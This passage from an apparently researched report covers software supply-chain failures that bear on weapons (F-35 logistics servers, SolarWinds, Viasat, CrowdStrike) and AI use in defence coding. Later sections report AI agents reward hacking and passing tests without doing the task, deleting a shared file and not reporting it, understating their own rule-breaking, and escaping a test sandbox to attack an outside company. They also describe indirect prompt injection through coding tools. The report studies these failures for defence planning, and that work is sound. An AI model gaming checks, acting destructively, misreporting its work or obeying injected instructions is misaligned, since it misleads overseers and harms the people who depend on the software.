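The test team tried a small version of this in August 2023. It switched off a squadron server and kept four F-35As operating for six flying days using only the maintainers' laptops, which lack many of the server's applications and much of its data. After switching the server back on, the team needed three more flying days to reconcile the two sets of records.

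The trial confirmed Bogdan's claim that losing the server doesn't ground the jets at once, but it didn't show that they could keep flying for 30 days. Recovery took half as long as the outage, so if the work grew in proportion, 30 flying days offline would require another 15 for recovery. The real figure could be lower, because some of the work may take the same time after any outage, or higher, because mistakes in records kept by hand can lead to further mistakes.

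The test conditions were also favorable. The unit knew the date in advance and had time to prepare. The trial used four aircraft, while a squadron generally has between 10 and 24. Only the unclassified server was off, and the classified one remained available. DOT&E described the trial as limited in scope and duration, and the table of its detailed results is missing from the released text.

Maintainers found Lockheed's instructions for working without its server useful but incomplete. The test team recommended more detailed instructions, along with forms and tools that would make an outage less risky. The gaps matter in practice because a squadron can't ask the contractor to fill them if the contractor's own systems have failed.

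A second trial, in late July and early August 2024, came closer to Lockheed's version of the claim. The testers left the squadron server running but cut its link to the national server. Given those dates, the trial can't have tested a full 30 days either. The testers were still analysing the data when DOT&E wrote its account of that year, and its account of fiscal 2025 gives no results. The program planned to improve offline operation in an ODIN release due in early 2026, though ODIN has a history of delays.

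According to DOT&E, the second trial completed the planned tests of disconnected operation. The published accounts don't describe an unannounced outage, a whole squadron working offline in combat conditions, or a failure that affects every squadron at the same time. During such a fleet-wide failure, thousands of maintainers would need help from the same contractor, and parts tracking would fail across the supply chain. In 2016, when ALIS had no backup for its national or top-level servers, officials told GAO they had begun looking into buying up to two more top-level units but had set aside no money for them.

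The accounts also don't describe a trial in which the server stays on but supplies wrong data. Maintainers know to switch to their laptops when a server shuts down, but false records give them no such warning. Once someone notices the false records, the squadron has to work out which records are true before reconnecting the laptops, because reconnecting could copy bad data onto them. That could easily take longer than three days.

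## What civilian cases of compromised and faulty updates show

The Pentagon keeps most results of its security tests secret, so much of the public evidence about bad updates comes from ordinary software companies. A search of public reports turned up no case in which a maker's update, sabotaged or faulty, disabled a weapon in service or made it attack the wrong thing. *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces* (Paulus, 2025), a survey of software incidents that have affected militaries, doesn't describe one either. Bad part records have grounded sound F-35s, but the cause was errors in a logistics database, not a software update. Another F-35 software release, 30R08, was faulty, but the test team stopped it before squadrons got it.

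Such a case may still have occurred without being reported. Armed forces often keep attacks secret, as Paulus points out, and faults can go unnoticed.

### The nearest military cases

Several of the incidents in Paulus's survey are *supply-chain compromises*, attacks that reach their target through a trusted supplier's product or update. Between 2013 and 2018, people linked to Chinese intelligence got into the systems of Huntington Ingalls through its cloud provider. The company is the largest American military shipbuilder and builds nuclear-powered submarines. The intruders were part of a campaign to steal designs, and Paulus doesn't report that they changed any software. But they had gained access to the contractor's systems, which is also the first step towards a harmful update.

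A closer case involves Chinese consumer drones that Russian troops convert for war. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front writes replacement *firmware* (the basic software stored in a device) that removes the maker's flight limits and helps the drones resist false GPS signals. Service centres install it from special laptops, which get new versions from the group's servers. In July 2025 hackers broke into those servers, put false messages on the laptops and shut the system down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

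Shakirov estimates in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network* that the shutdown could delay the conversion of 500 or more drones a day. That estimate relies on the volunteers' own totals, which outsiders can't verify. The volunteers checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and said nobody had altered it. The hackers therefore seem to have delayed new weapons without affecting those already in use.

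Ukraine made a stronger claim about a similar Russian project in 2024. Kyiv Post reported that an attack on the project's servers stopped a friend-or-foe identification system and that Russian forces lost access to their drones. Shakirov, describing what looks like the same attack, mentions only that users couldn't update their drone controllers. If the Ukrainian version is right, an attack on a software supplier impaired drones already in use, though the supplier was again a volunteer group, not the drones' maker.

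In July 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence also claimed to have hacked a manufacturer, the Russian drone company Gaskar Group. BeyondMachines' *Ukrainian cyber attack targets Russian drone manufacturer Gaskar Group* (2025) lists stolen design documents and 250 crippled servers and workstations. This is one side's account too, and the damage it describes is to the company's own computers.

### SolarWinds and the poisoned update

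SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that organisations use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into the company's systems by January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). In October 2019 the intruders practised inserting code into Orion. In February 2020 they began inserting a *backdoor*, a hidden way into any computer that ran the program. Customers could download updates containing the backdoor from late March to early June.

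After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks. It then collected information about the customer's systems and contacted the intruders, who chose which customers to pursue. A security firm found the first evidence in November 2020 and made it public in December.

A customer with a full copy of Orion's source code couldn't have found the backdoor in it. SolarWinds says the intruders left the stored source code alone and changed the program only while the company's build computers were assembling it. SolarWinds then gave the altered program a valid signature. To catch the change, a customer would have needed to build the program independently from the source code and compare it with the version SolarWinds shipped. A two-week trial on a few machines would probably also have missed the backdoor, since it did nothing for about that long.

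Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, and SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. CISA (2021), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, had also said in a joint statement with the FBI and others that the intruders went on to hack only a small share of customers. Nine federal agencies were among the victims, according to a White House official whom GAO interviewed. Paulus also counts Defense Department systems among those the intruders reached, but the news article Paulus cites reports that US Cyber Command had "no evidence" of this.

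Some of the 18,000 never installed the update. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the intruders. But the number of victims was low mostly because the intruders wanted information from particular organisations. GAO notes that the same access would have let them do far more destructive things. Code written for sabotage could act without instructions wherever somebody installed it, and its reach would then depend on the number of installations.

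In December 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions. Agencies then had to rebuild systems and reset accounts, and some were still doing this more than a year later. GAO warned that the intruders might have kept other, undiscovered ways in, so deleting the bad update wasn't enough to get rid of them. The attack was one reason for a presidential order on cybersecurity in May 2021.

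SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate logins, and compares the results. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to make the same change in all three. This is a good defence against the kind of attack that happened in 2020, and a contractor that builds weapon software could copy it. The comparison wouldn't catch a harmful change in the source code, because all three builds would include it.

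An attacker can also compromise a component that many companies use. Between 2022 and 2024, one or more unknown people took over the maintenance of XZ Utils, a free component used in remote access to Linux servers, and added a backdoor. Paulus writes that the backdoor could have given them control of most of the world's servers, but that a series of coincidences exposed it before it did any damage. A contractor that included such a component in its product would have distributed the backdoor without an intruder entering its network.

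### Viasat and the management network

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite internet company, didn't require anyone to install anything. Viasat had bought the European satellite network KA-SAT in 2021, and another company, Skylogic, still ran the ground equipment for it. At about 5 p.m. on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers tried to log in to a management centre in Turin and succeeded after several failures, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. From there they could see how many of the customers' modems were online, and a few hours later they reached the server that sent the modems their software.

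Viasat saw the first hostile traffic at 03:02 UTC the next morning. In the 45 minutes after about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline. Commands from the network had overwritten data that the modems needed to connect. The hackers also used other modems to flood the network with traffic, which made it harder for customers to stay online.

In its first account, in March 2022, Viasat said the hackers had used legitimate management commands and that it had no evidence they had used the normal update process. In 2023 its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said the update server had delivered the destructive program. These accounts could both be true if the hackers used that server but skipped the usual release steps. Either way, nobody had a new release to test or approve beforehand. If a drone or a jammer accepts maintenance commands from its maker's servers, a signature check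 on updates may not protect it from a command to erase its memory.

The network's operators saw the modems disappear almost immediately but couldn't prevent it. They had the network largely stable within hours and fully stable within days. The modems took longer to restore. Some recovered through an over-the-air update, while others needed a factory reset or a replacement, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by the time of its March account. Colaluca put the number of modems knocked offline at 40,000 to 45,000, and thousands never came back. Viasat rebuilt much of the network from scratch. In 2022 Viasat had blamed a badly configured remote-access device, but a year later Colaluca said the company still didn't know how the hackers had first got access.

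American and European officials concluded that the attack was meant to disrupt the communications of Ukraine's government and military. According to Paulus, it isn't clear how well this worked, partly because Ukrainian forces also had Starlink. Viasat said the attack didn't affect the government customers it managed directly. But it caused 5,800 wind turbines in Germany to malfunction, and Colaluca said the company hadn't known that a large wind farm depended on the service. A supplier may also not know which military customers depend on it, particularly when it sells through distributors, as Viasat did.

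The attackers also chose their moment. The attack cost Ukraine many of its satellite links in the first hours of an invasion.

### CrowdStrike and the unchecked field

The largest of these failures was an honest mistake by CrowdStrike, which sells Falcon, a security program that runs in the innermost part of Windows. The company regularly sends Falcon small data files describing new signs of an attack, so that customers don't have to wait for a new version of the program.

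CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a February 2024 version of the program, which introduced a new type of data entry with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare them with. This did no harm at first. In CrowdStrike's automated tests and the first several files it sent to customers, the 21st field contained a *wildcard*, a symbol that matches anything, so the program never looked for the missing value.

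On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update file that made its security software check a 21st value in a list that held only 20. The software read memory outside the list and crashed Windows on an estimated 8.5 million machines.

CrowdStrike had a tool that checked each data file before release, but the tool was also built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. This illustrates the problem with shared tests, because the check contained the same mistake as the file. New versions of the program went through much more testing, including stress tests, deliberate faults and Microsoft's certification scheme. But for data files, CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of entry once and then relied mainly on the checking tool. It also sent the July file to all its customers without trying it on a few first.

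If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to 1 per cent of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, provided someone then stopped the release. Someone almost certainly would have, because crashes are hard to overlook.

People had to reset the machines by hand, and those with encrypted discs needed someone physically present. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online. CrowdStrike corrected the program, added tests for every field, introduced staged releases and let customers decide when and where to install new data files. It also hired two outside firms to review the code. The Pentagon and several defence contractors used Falcon, but according to Paulus the Pentagon's operations were officially not affected.

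### Could a mission data file fail in the same way?

Like CrowdStrike's update files, an F-35's mission data file describes threats, is separate from the program that reads it, and has to be distributed quickly.

A correct new entry could also expose an old error in the program. Suppose the software has room for 16 operating modes per radar but mishandles the sixteenth. Nothing goes wrong for years, because no known radar has more than 12. Then an enemy introduces a radar with 16, engineers add an accurate entry for it, and the warning display fails when a jet flies near that radar.

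CrowdStrike wrote both the data file and the program that read it, whereas the American military writes most F-35 mission data and Lockheed Martin writes the software that reads it. A second organisation may notice things the first has missed, but the military's engineers may also know less about the program's hidden limits. They do have laboratories with the jet's electronics and simulated radars, so they can run a new file through the real program, which CrowdStrike didn't do with each new entry. It is less clear how much of this testing the laboratories could still do if a file had to go out within hours.

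An error in the F-35 file might take longer to discover. An ordinary Windows event triggered CrowdStrike's error, so the machines crashed soon after they received the file. But an error that only an enemy radar can trigger could stay hidden throughout peacetime.

CrowdStrike's corrections would help with a crash but not with a wrong label. The program now checks that it has the right number of values and doesn't read past the end of the list, but a file that marks a friendly radar as hostile can have the right number of values. The incident is therefore good evidence that a small data file can degrade a large fleet, but very little evidence about whether such a file can redirect a fleet.

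### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly ten years, engineers in China helped maintain Microsoft computers that store some of the Pentagon's data. The data was unclassified but included material that directly supports military operations. The Pentagon requires people who handle it to be American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft got around this rule by hiring "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, to enter the foreign engineers' commands for them. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

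A job began when an engineer in China opened a work request. An escort in the United States accepted it, and the two met on a video call. The engineer briefly explained the task, such as installing an update or changing a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's system.

Many escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience, and one job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and listed technical skills as a bonus. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script with a name like "fix servers" did something malicious, though he thought the damage it could do was limited.

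Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data and that an internal process reviewed requests. People who had helped set up the system pointed to its recordings and activity logs, which could help investigators afterwards but don't help the person at the keyboard refuse a bad command. A former manager said officials had suggested early on that Microsoft hire Americans to do the work directly, but that this would have cost too much.

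The escorts closely fit the definition of uninformed approval because they had the authority to stop a change but no way to judge it. Most of the officials above them didn't know the escorts existed. Microsoft said it had told the government, but former Pentagon chief information officer John Sherman said, "I probably should have known about this." ProPublica later found that Microsoft had left key details out of the security plans it gave the Pentagon.

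Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud within days or weeks of the July report. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an investigation and an outside audit that was to include the code the Chinese engineers had submitted, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. In September new Pentagon rules banned staff in adversarial countries, required escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned, and made companies log every command. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that the ban was law by the end of the year. Neither the audit nor the investigation seems to have produced a public result, and there is no public evidence that any of the engineers did harm.

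The requirement for qualified escorts probably matters more than the ban. An American or British engineer can also make a serious mistake, and an unqualified escort would paste it in without noticing. Air Force program offices that are short of software engineers have a similar weakness.

Officials who approve whole systems can also lack the evidence they need. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, describe reviewers for a federal security program who complained in 2024 that a large Microsoft cloud product lacked "proper detailed security documentation". The program authorised the product even though the reviewers couldn't vouch for its security. Unlike the escorts, these reviewers knew what evidence they lacked, so the program at least took the risk knowingly.

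### How far weapons resemble these systems

Weapons share the features that let these failures spread. Aircraft of one type run much the same software, as CrowdStrike's customers did, and F-35 squadrons trust what they receive from the single unit in Fort Worth.

The differences mostly concern how quickly somebody would notice a problem and how easily they could fix it.

| Case | How long before somebody noticed | Who noticed |
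|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About eight months after the first poisoned update | A security firm |
| Viasat | About 11 hours after the first login attempts | The network's operators |
| CrowdStrike | Five months after the error entered the program, but very soon after the file that triggered it | Users whose machines crashed |
| Microsoft's escorts | Nearly ten years | Reporters |

People noticed the Viasat and CrowdStrike failures because equipment stopped working. The two hidden problems lasted much longer, and outsiders exposed both. Far fewer outsiders examine a weapon. Thousands of organisations ran Orion on their own networks, where their security staff could watch what it did, but no security company has F-35s to examine. The Pentagon's testers are the nearest equivalent, and they have been missing planned security tests of the F-35. Because weapons are fielded in small numbers, a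 bad update can affect fewer machines, but a hidden change may also survive for longer.

The lack of a network connection protected some of SolarWinds' customers, and Paulus thinks it reduces the current risk to large weapons. Olejnik, a security researcher, cites a French military academy's report that weapons have few points of entry and use unusual technology, which makes an attack harder to prepare. But he adds that a compromised supplier remains a risk. *Defense Department Confirms Critical Cyber-attack* (Prince, 2010) reports that in 2008 a flash drive brought malicious code into the US military's Central Command, where it spread undetected on classified and unclassified systems. Weapons are also losing the protection of being disconnected. GAO found in 2018 that American weapons were more networked than ever before, and armed forces have been adding connections since.

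Slow approval can protect users if someone else finds the problem before they install the update. An Orion customer that waited 13 months, as long as two recent F-35 releases spent in testing, would have avoided the backdoor because the security firm exposed it within that time. But the firm could find it only because somebody was already running the compromised software. If all users wait, the delay helps only if testers use it to look for hidden changes. A short delay would have been enough to protect CrowdStrike customers, as long as other customers had installed the faulty file first.

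Weapons would probably be harder to repair than civilian equipment. CrowdStrike's faulty file and the attack on Viasat both disabled the equipment that needed to receive the fix, so people had to repair computers in person and ship replacement modems across Europe. A drone that can't start its radio would also be unable to download a fix. Viasat could replace ruined modems from stock, but an air force doesn't have a stock of spare fighters, so maintainers would need a way to restore the old software by hand, using tools that don't depend on the contractor's servers.

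## What is known about AI in writing and testing defence software

Weapons makers and the military's own programmers now use AI for some of their software work. Most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell the software or the AI, and they describe successes more often than they give numbers. The risk depends on the task, because a model that drafts code for a person to check has much less influence than one that also writes the tests, or one that prepares the data a weapon uses to identify targets.

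### Where contractors and the military use AI

In slides about its 2024 experiments, Lockheed Martin (2025) listed uses of generative AI from requirements and design through programming and test cases to automated deployment. Because these were trials, they show that the company was interested in using AI throughout this process but do not show that it relied on AI for weapons.

Greg Forrest, a Lockheed vice president, gave more specific examples at a January 2026 conference, according to Aerospace America. He said that the Navy and Lockheed had used AI to develop updates for destroyers shooting down missiles and drones in the Red Sea, and that Lockheed's software had helped crews filter out false alarms. This is very close to the imaginary radar filter, but "used AI to develop" could mean that a model wrote the code, sorted radar recordings for the engineers, or became part of the filter.

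Lockheed also sells its AI platform to other companies through a subsidiary, Astris AI. One of the first customers, X-Bow, uses it in rocket production. If many suppliers adopt the same platform, a fault in it could affect several weapons that otherwise share no code.

Much less is public about the newer firms. Anduril and Palantir sell AI to the military, but public reports from 2026 don't show how much of their weapon code AI writes or who reviews it. Other companies' announcements can be misleading because some concern AI that the military would use aboard its equipment, not AI that writes the equipment's software. In March 2026, for example, Military Embedded Systems reported that BAE Systems and Scale AI would put AI agents into defence platforms, and that Saab and Cohere would explore AI tools for a surveillance aircraft.

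The military's own programmers seem to have started later. On 19 February 2026 the Pentagon asked companies to offer AI coding tools, according to MeriTalk. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users* reports that officials thought their developers lacked tools that were "commonplace in the commercial sector". The officials wanted assistants that suggest code in an editor and *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some of these tools would have to run on networks with no outside connection. By 2026 a Navy weapons centre was reviewing AI-generated code and rejecting about 70 per cent of it.

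Forrest's main example of AI in testing was Orion, NASA's crewed spacecraft, for which AI-generated tests check new code for defects. Orion isn't a weapon, but a software defect could kill its crew. He also described an AI assistant for the Joint Simulation Environment, a virtual battlefield in which the Air Force and Navy try out new fighter capabilities. Operators can ask it questions and have it set up test scenarios. This could make testing broader, because operators who can set up a scenario in minutes will probably try more of them.

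The case most relevant to redirecting a weapon involves an AI model that helps identify *emitters* (radars and other sources of radio signals). Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that it had flown an F-35 with this model. The model showed its own identification of an emitter on the pilot's display, which the company called a first for a tactical AI model in flight. After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight.

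The test, called Project Overwatch, was a demonstration, and Lockheed said only that the results would inform future development. If something like it entered service, a model that the contractor built and trained would do part of a job that now depends on mission data files, most of which the American military writes. An engineer can read a radar's entry in such a file, but a trained model has no such entries, so the engineer has to test it with signals. Training a model to recognise a new radar can also change how it labels old ones, much as new F-35 releases have broken functions that used to work. Retraining takes minutes, but repeating the tests for every known radar would presumably take longer.

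No public source describes an AI system that approves software releases for weapons. But Pentagon staff built more than 103,000 AI agents in under five weeks for office work on unclassified networks, according to TechRadar. If an official someday approves a release after reading only an AI-written summary of the test results, a person will still have signed it, but that person will know only what the AI reported about the tests.

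### What the rules require

The Pentagon's instruction on accelerated mission software is the closest thing to a rule on AI-written weapon code. It requires human review of critical AI-generated changes and a record of the models used. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September, as Harper reported.

The record discloses AI use only within the project, so a squadron commander or a foreign buyer might not learn that a model wrote part of a release. Code written before September may have no such record, and it will stay in service for decades.

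In February, the Pentagon requested tools that automatically mark AI-generated code. These would help the military's own teams, but a programmer who copies code from a separate chat window would have to mark it by hand.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Programmers usually judge an AI agent's work by running tests, but the agent can pass them without doing what the programmer wanted. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Reward hacking is hard to measure because people and AI judges both miss cases. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks, designed so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one.

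If an agent writing the radar filter can see the contractor's 200 test recordings, it could write code that recognises each one and returns the expected answer. The filter would pass all 200 tests but be useless at sea. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a related problem in coding evaluations, in which agents use information they wouldn't have in the real situation.

This matters so much for safety-critical software because engineers cannot test every situation, so they test a sample and infer the rest. If 200 recordings are a fair random sample of what the radar will meet, and a filter that was not written to fit them handles them all, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of situations (roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). If the agent wrote the code to fit those 200 recordings, passing them all is not evidence that the filter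 will work in other situations.

People do this too, as when Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests and cut the car's emissions only during them. For both people and AI, the remedy is similar and involves hiding some tests from whoever writes the code.

### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times.

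| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an AI agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Tests could still pass afterwards, because the agent did free up the space.

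A contractor whose agents did 1,000 tasks like these could expect about 8 cases of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Smaller differences between models are less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, the plausible range is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so AI developers can't train on them, but it also sells evaluations to those developers and so has some interest in staying on good terms with them.

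These results give a program office a practical reason to read the record of models that the new instruction requires. One model can cheat nearly eighty times as often as another, so an office that knows only that the contractor used AI knows very little about the risk.

All five models cheated when Britain's AI Security Institute tested their hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute defined cheating as breaking an explicit rule or going outside the permitted scope, and nobody had told the models to cheat. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and the institute treats the totals as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. When asked afterwards, the models said less than half the time that what they had done was wrong. A reviewer who relies on an agent's own account of its work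 could therefore be misled.

### Teams of agents

Contractors may divide a large job among several agents, as they do among people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's models and usually ran each arrangement about 30 times.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to use, and the researchers scored the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so even perfect choices would have cost $1,480 on average, and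 the agents could not fully meet both goals.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means they missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

The main reason seems to be that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Each kept to its own module. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they found fewer of its dangerous errors, and they were less likely to fix those they found. Across the models, the single agent led the team by an average of 24 points. The lead shrank to about 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether an agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

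The radar filter involves a similar choice, between missing missiles and giving the crew false alarms. If one agent writes the code that removes clutter and another writes the code that ranks threats, each part may pass its own tests, but together they may discard a missile.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. This is worrying because a second AI reviewer is the obvious cheap safeguard. The best results came from having the manager write down the safety requirements first and making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it. A contractor could easily do the same, or give that responsibility to a person.

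The results were weaker on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points on this task, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Missing checks explained less of the difference. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

Cheating can also spread within a group of AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six models. When agents knew that anything passing the visible tests would count, a third cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated.

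Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of the agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. So a contractor that rejects a bad change should also remove it from the record its other agents read. Human investigators need to keep a copy, but they can store it where the agents have no access.

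### Whether these results apply to weapons

None of these experiments involved weapon software, and no public case shows an AI system altering a fielded weapon on its own initiative. Nobody outside the companies has the data to say whether contractors' agents cheat more or less than the tested ones. They might cheat less if they have narrow permissions and experienced reviewers, but they might cheat more because weapon code is often old and badly documented, and an agent that can't solve a problem properly has more reason to take a shortcut.

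The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because agents that can do long programming tasks are recent and most of the code they write for weapons has probably not reached a squadron yet.

More evidence comes from civilian use, though much of it is poor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints users posted online. Its 3,607 reports include 622 of destructive actions, 45 of tampering with tests and 15 of hidden backdoors. An AI classifier sorted the reports and nobody has verified them, so they are useful as examples but not for estimating how often such behaviour occurs.

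The incidents that institutions have confirmed are rarer but more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents in a British evaluation had also taken unauthorised actions online.

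The July case is relevant to weapons, although it didn't involve them. The agents apparently used Hugging Face only to get a better score. An agent trying only to pass the radar filter's tests could likewise alter a shared library or the test computer, and so affect a different weapon that its programmers had never mentioned.

### When someone compromises the coding tool

An attacker who can't get into a contractor's network may be able to tamper with the AI tool its programmers use. In July 2025 somebody inserted into Amazon's AI coding assistant an instruction to delete users' files, and Amazon sent it out in an official release. Amazon said in its security notice that a syntax error stopped the code from running. As with SolarWinds, customers would have been installing a genuine update from a supplier they trusted.

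An attacker can also plant instructions in something the tool reads, such as the documentation for a free component, without altering the tool itself. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, and may follow a command it finds in a manual. If a programmer at the radar company asked an agent to add a harmless component, the agent could make a change that the component's author wanted.

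Gray Swan also tests how well models resist manipulation, and the ranking is quite different from the one for cheating. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the hardest to manipulate, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3 per cent success rate over 15 attempts. A model that a contractor chooses because it seldom cheats may not resist attackers.

Anthropic's researchers also showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

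### When a model is withdrawn

A contractor that uses an outside company's AI model to write software can lose access if the company withdraws the model or a government orders it to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July, 19 days later. It isn't publicly known whether any weapon contractor was relying on them.

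In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute led to limits on contractors' use of the models. By 11 September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had alternatives by then, since ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on its AI portal on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

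A weapon already in service doesn't change when the contractor loses access to a coding model. The radar filter keeps running, just as a foreign F-35 keeps flying without new files. But a fault that appears during those 19 days may take longer to repair if the contractor's engineers have come to depend on the model to understand the code. The Commerce Department's order shows that a civilian office could cause such a delay without anyone in the military deciding to accept it.

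The replacement can also cause problems. Gray Swan's results suggest that a contractor that switched from Claude Fable 5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra might get somewhat more reliable agents, but one that switched to Grok 4.7 could get agents that cheat about twelve times as often. Contractors should therefore retest their software process after a rushed change of model, even if the programmers and their instructions stay the same. They could prepare by trying a second model before they need it and by making sure that some of their engineers can still work on the code without AI.

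### How AI can make weapon software safer

AI can use the same skills to write code and to find mistakes in it, including old ones that people have missed. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the high number, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). A model could, for example, read all of the F-35's old logistics code in a small fraction of the time a team of engineers would need, if the government or the contractor gave it access.

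The Army also wants to use AI for cyber defence. Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, reports that the Army has chosen AWS and WWT to support this effort, called Project Griffin.

Finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, about 4 per cent had been fixed, but the true share could be higher because some of the reports may be recent and the ledger may not show every repair.

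The gap between finding flaws and repairing them could easily be wider for weapons. A company can patch a web server the same day, whereas a new F-35 release can take more than a year to reach the squadrons. Until the repairs arrive, the list of remaining flaws is valuable to an enemy, who may also have AI that can find them independently. An office that plans to search its weapon software with AI should probably hire people to repair and retest the software at the same time.

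AI can also help to prove that code is correct. Engineers specify precisely what a program must or must not do, then construct a mathematical proof that it always complies, which a computer checks line by line. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input. This used to take years of expert work even for small programs, so hardly anyone did it. AI systems have become good at writing computer-checked proofs in mathematics, which should greatly reduce the work. The model that writes the proof doesn't need to be very trustworthy, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

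A proof of this kind could have shown that CrowdStrike's program might read past the end of its list, and it could show that a fault in an F-35's mission software can't reach the flight controls. In the 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach on an unmanned helicopter. The agency's testers started with control of one part of the helicopter's software and couldn't break into the rest.

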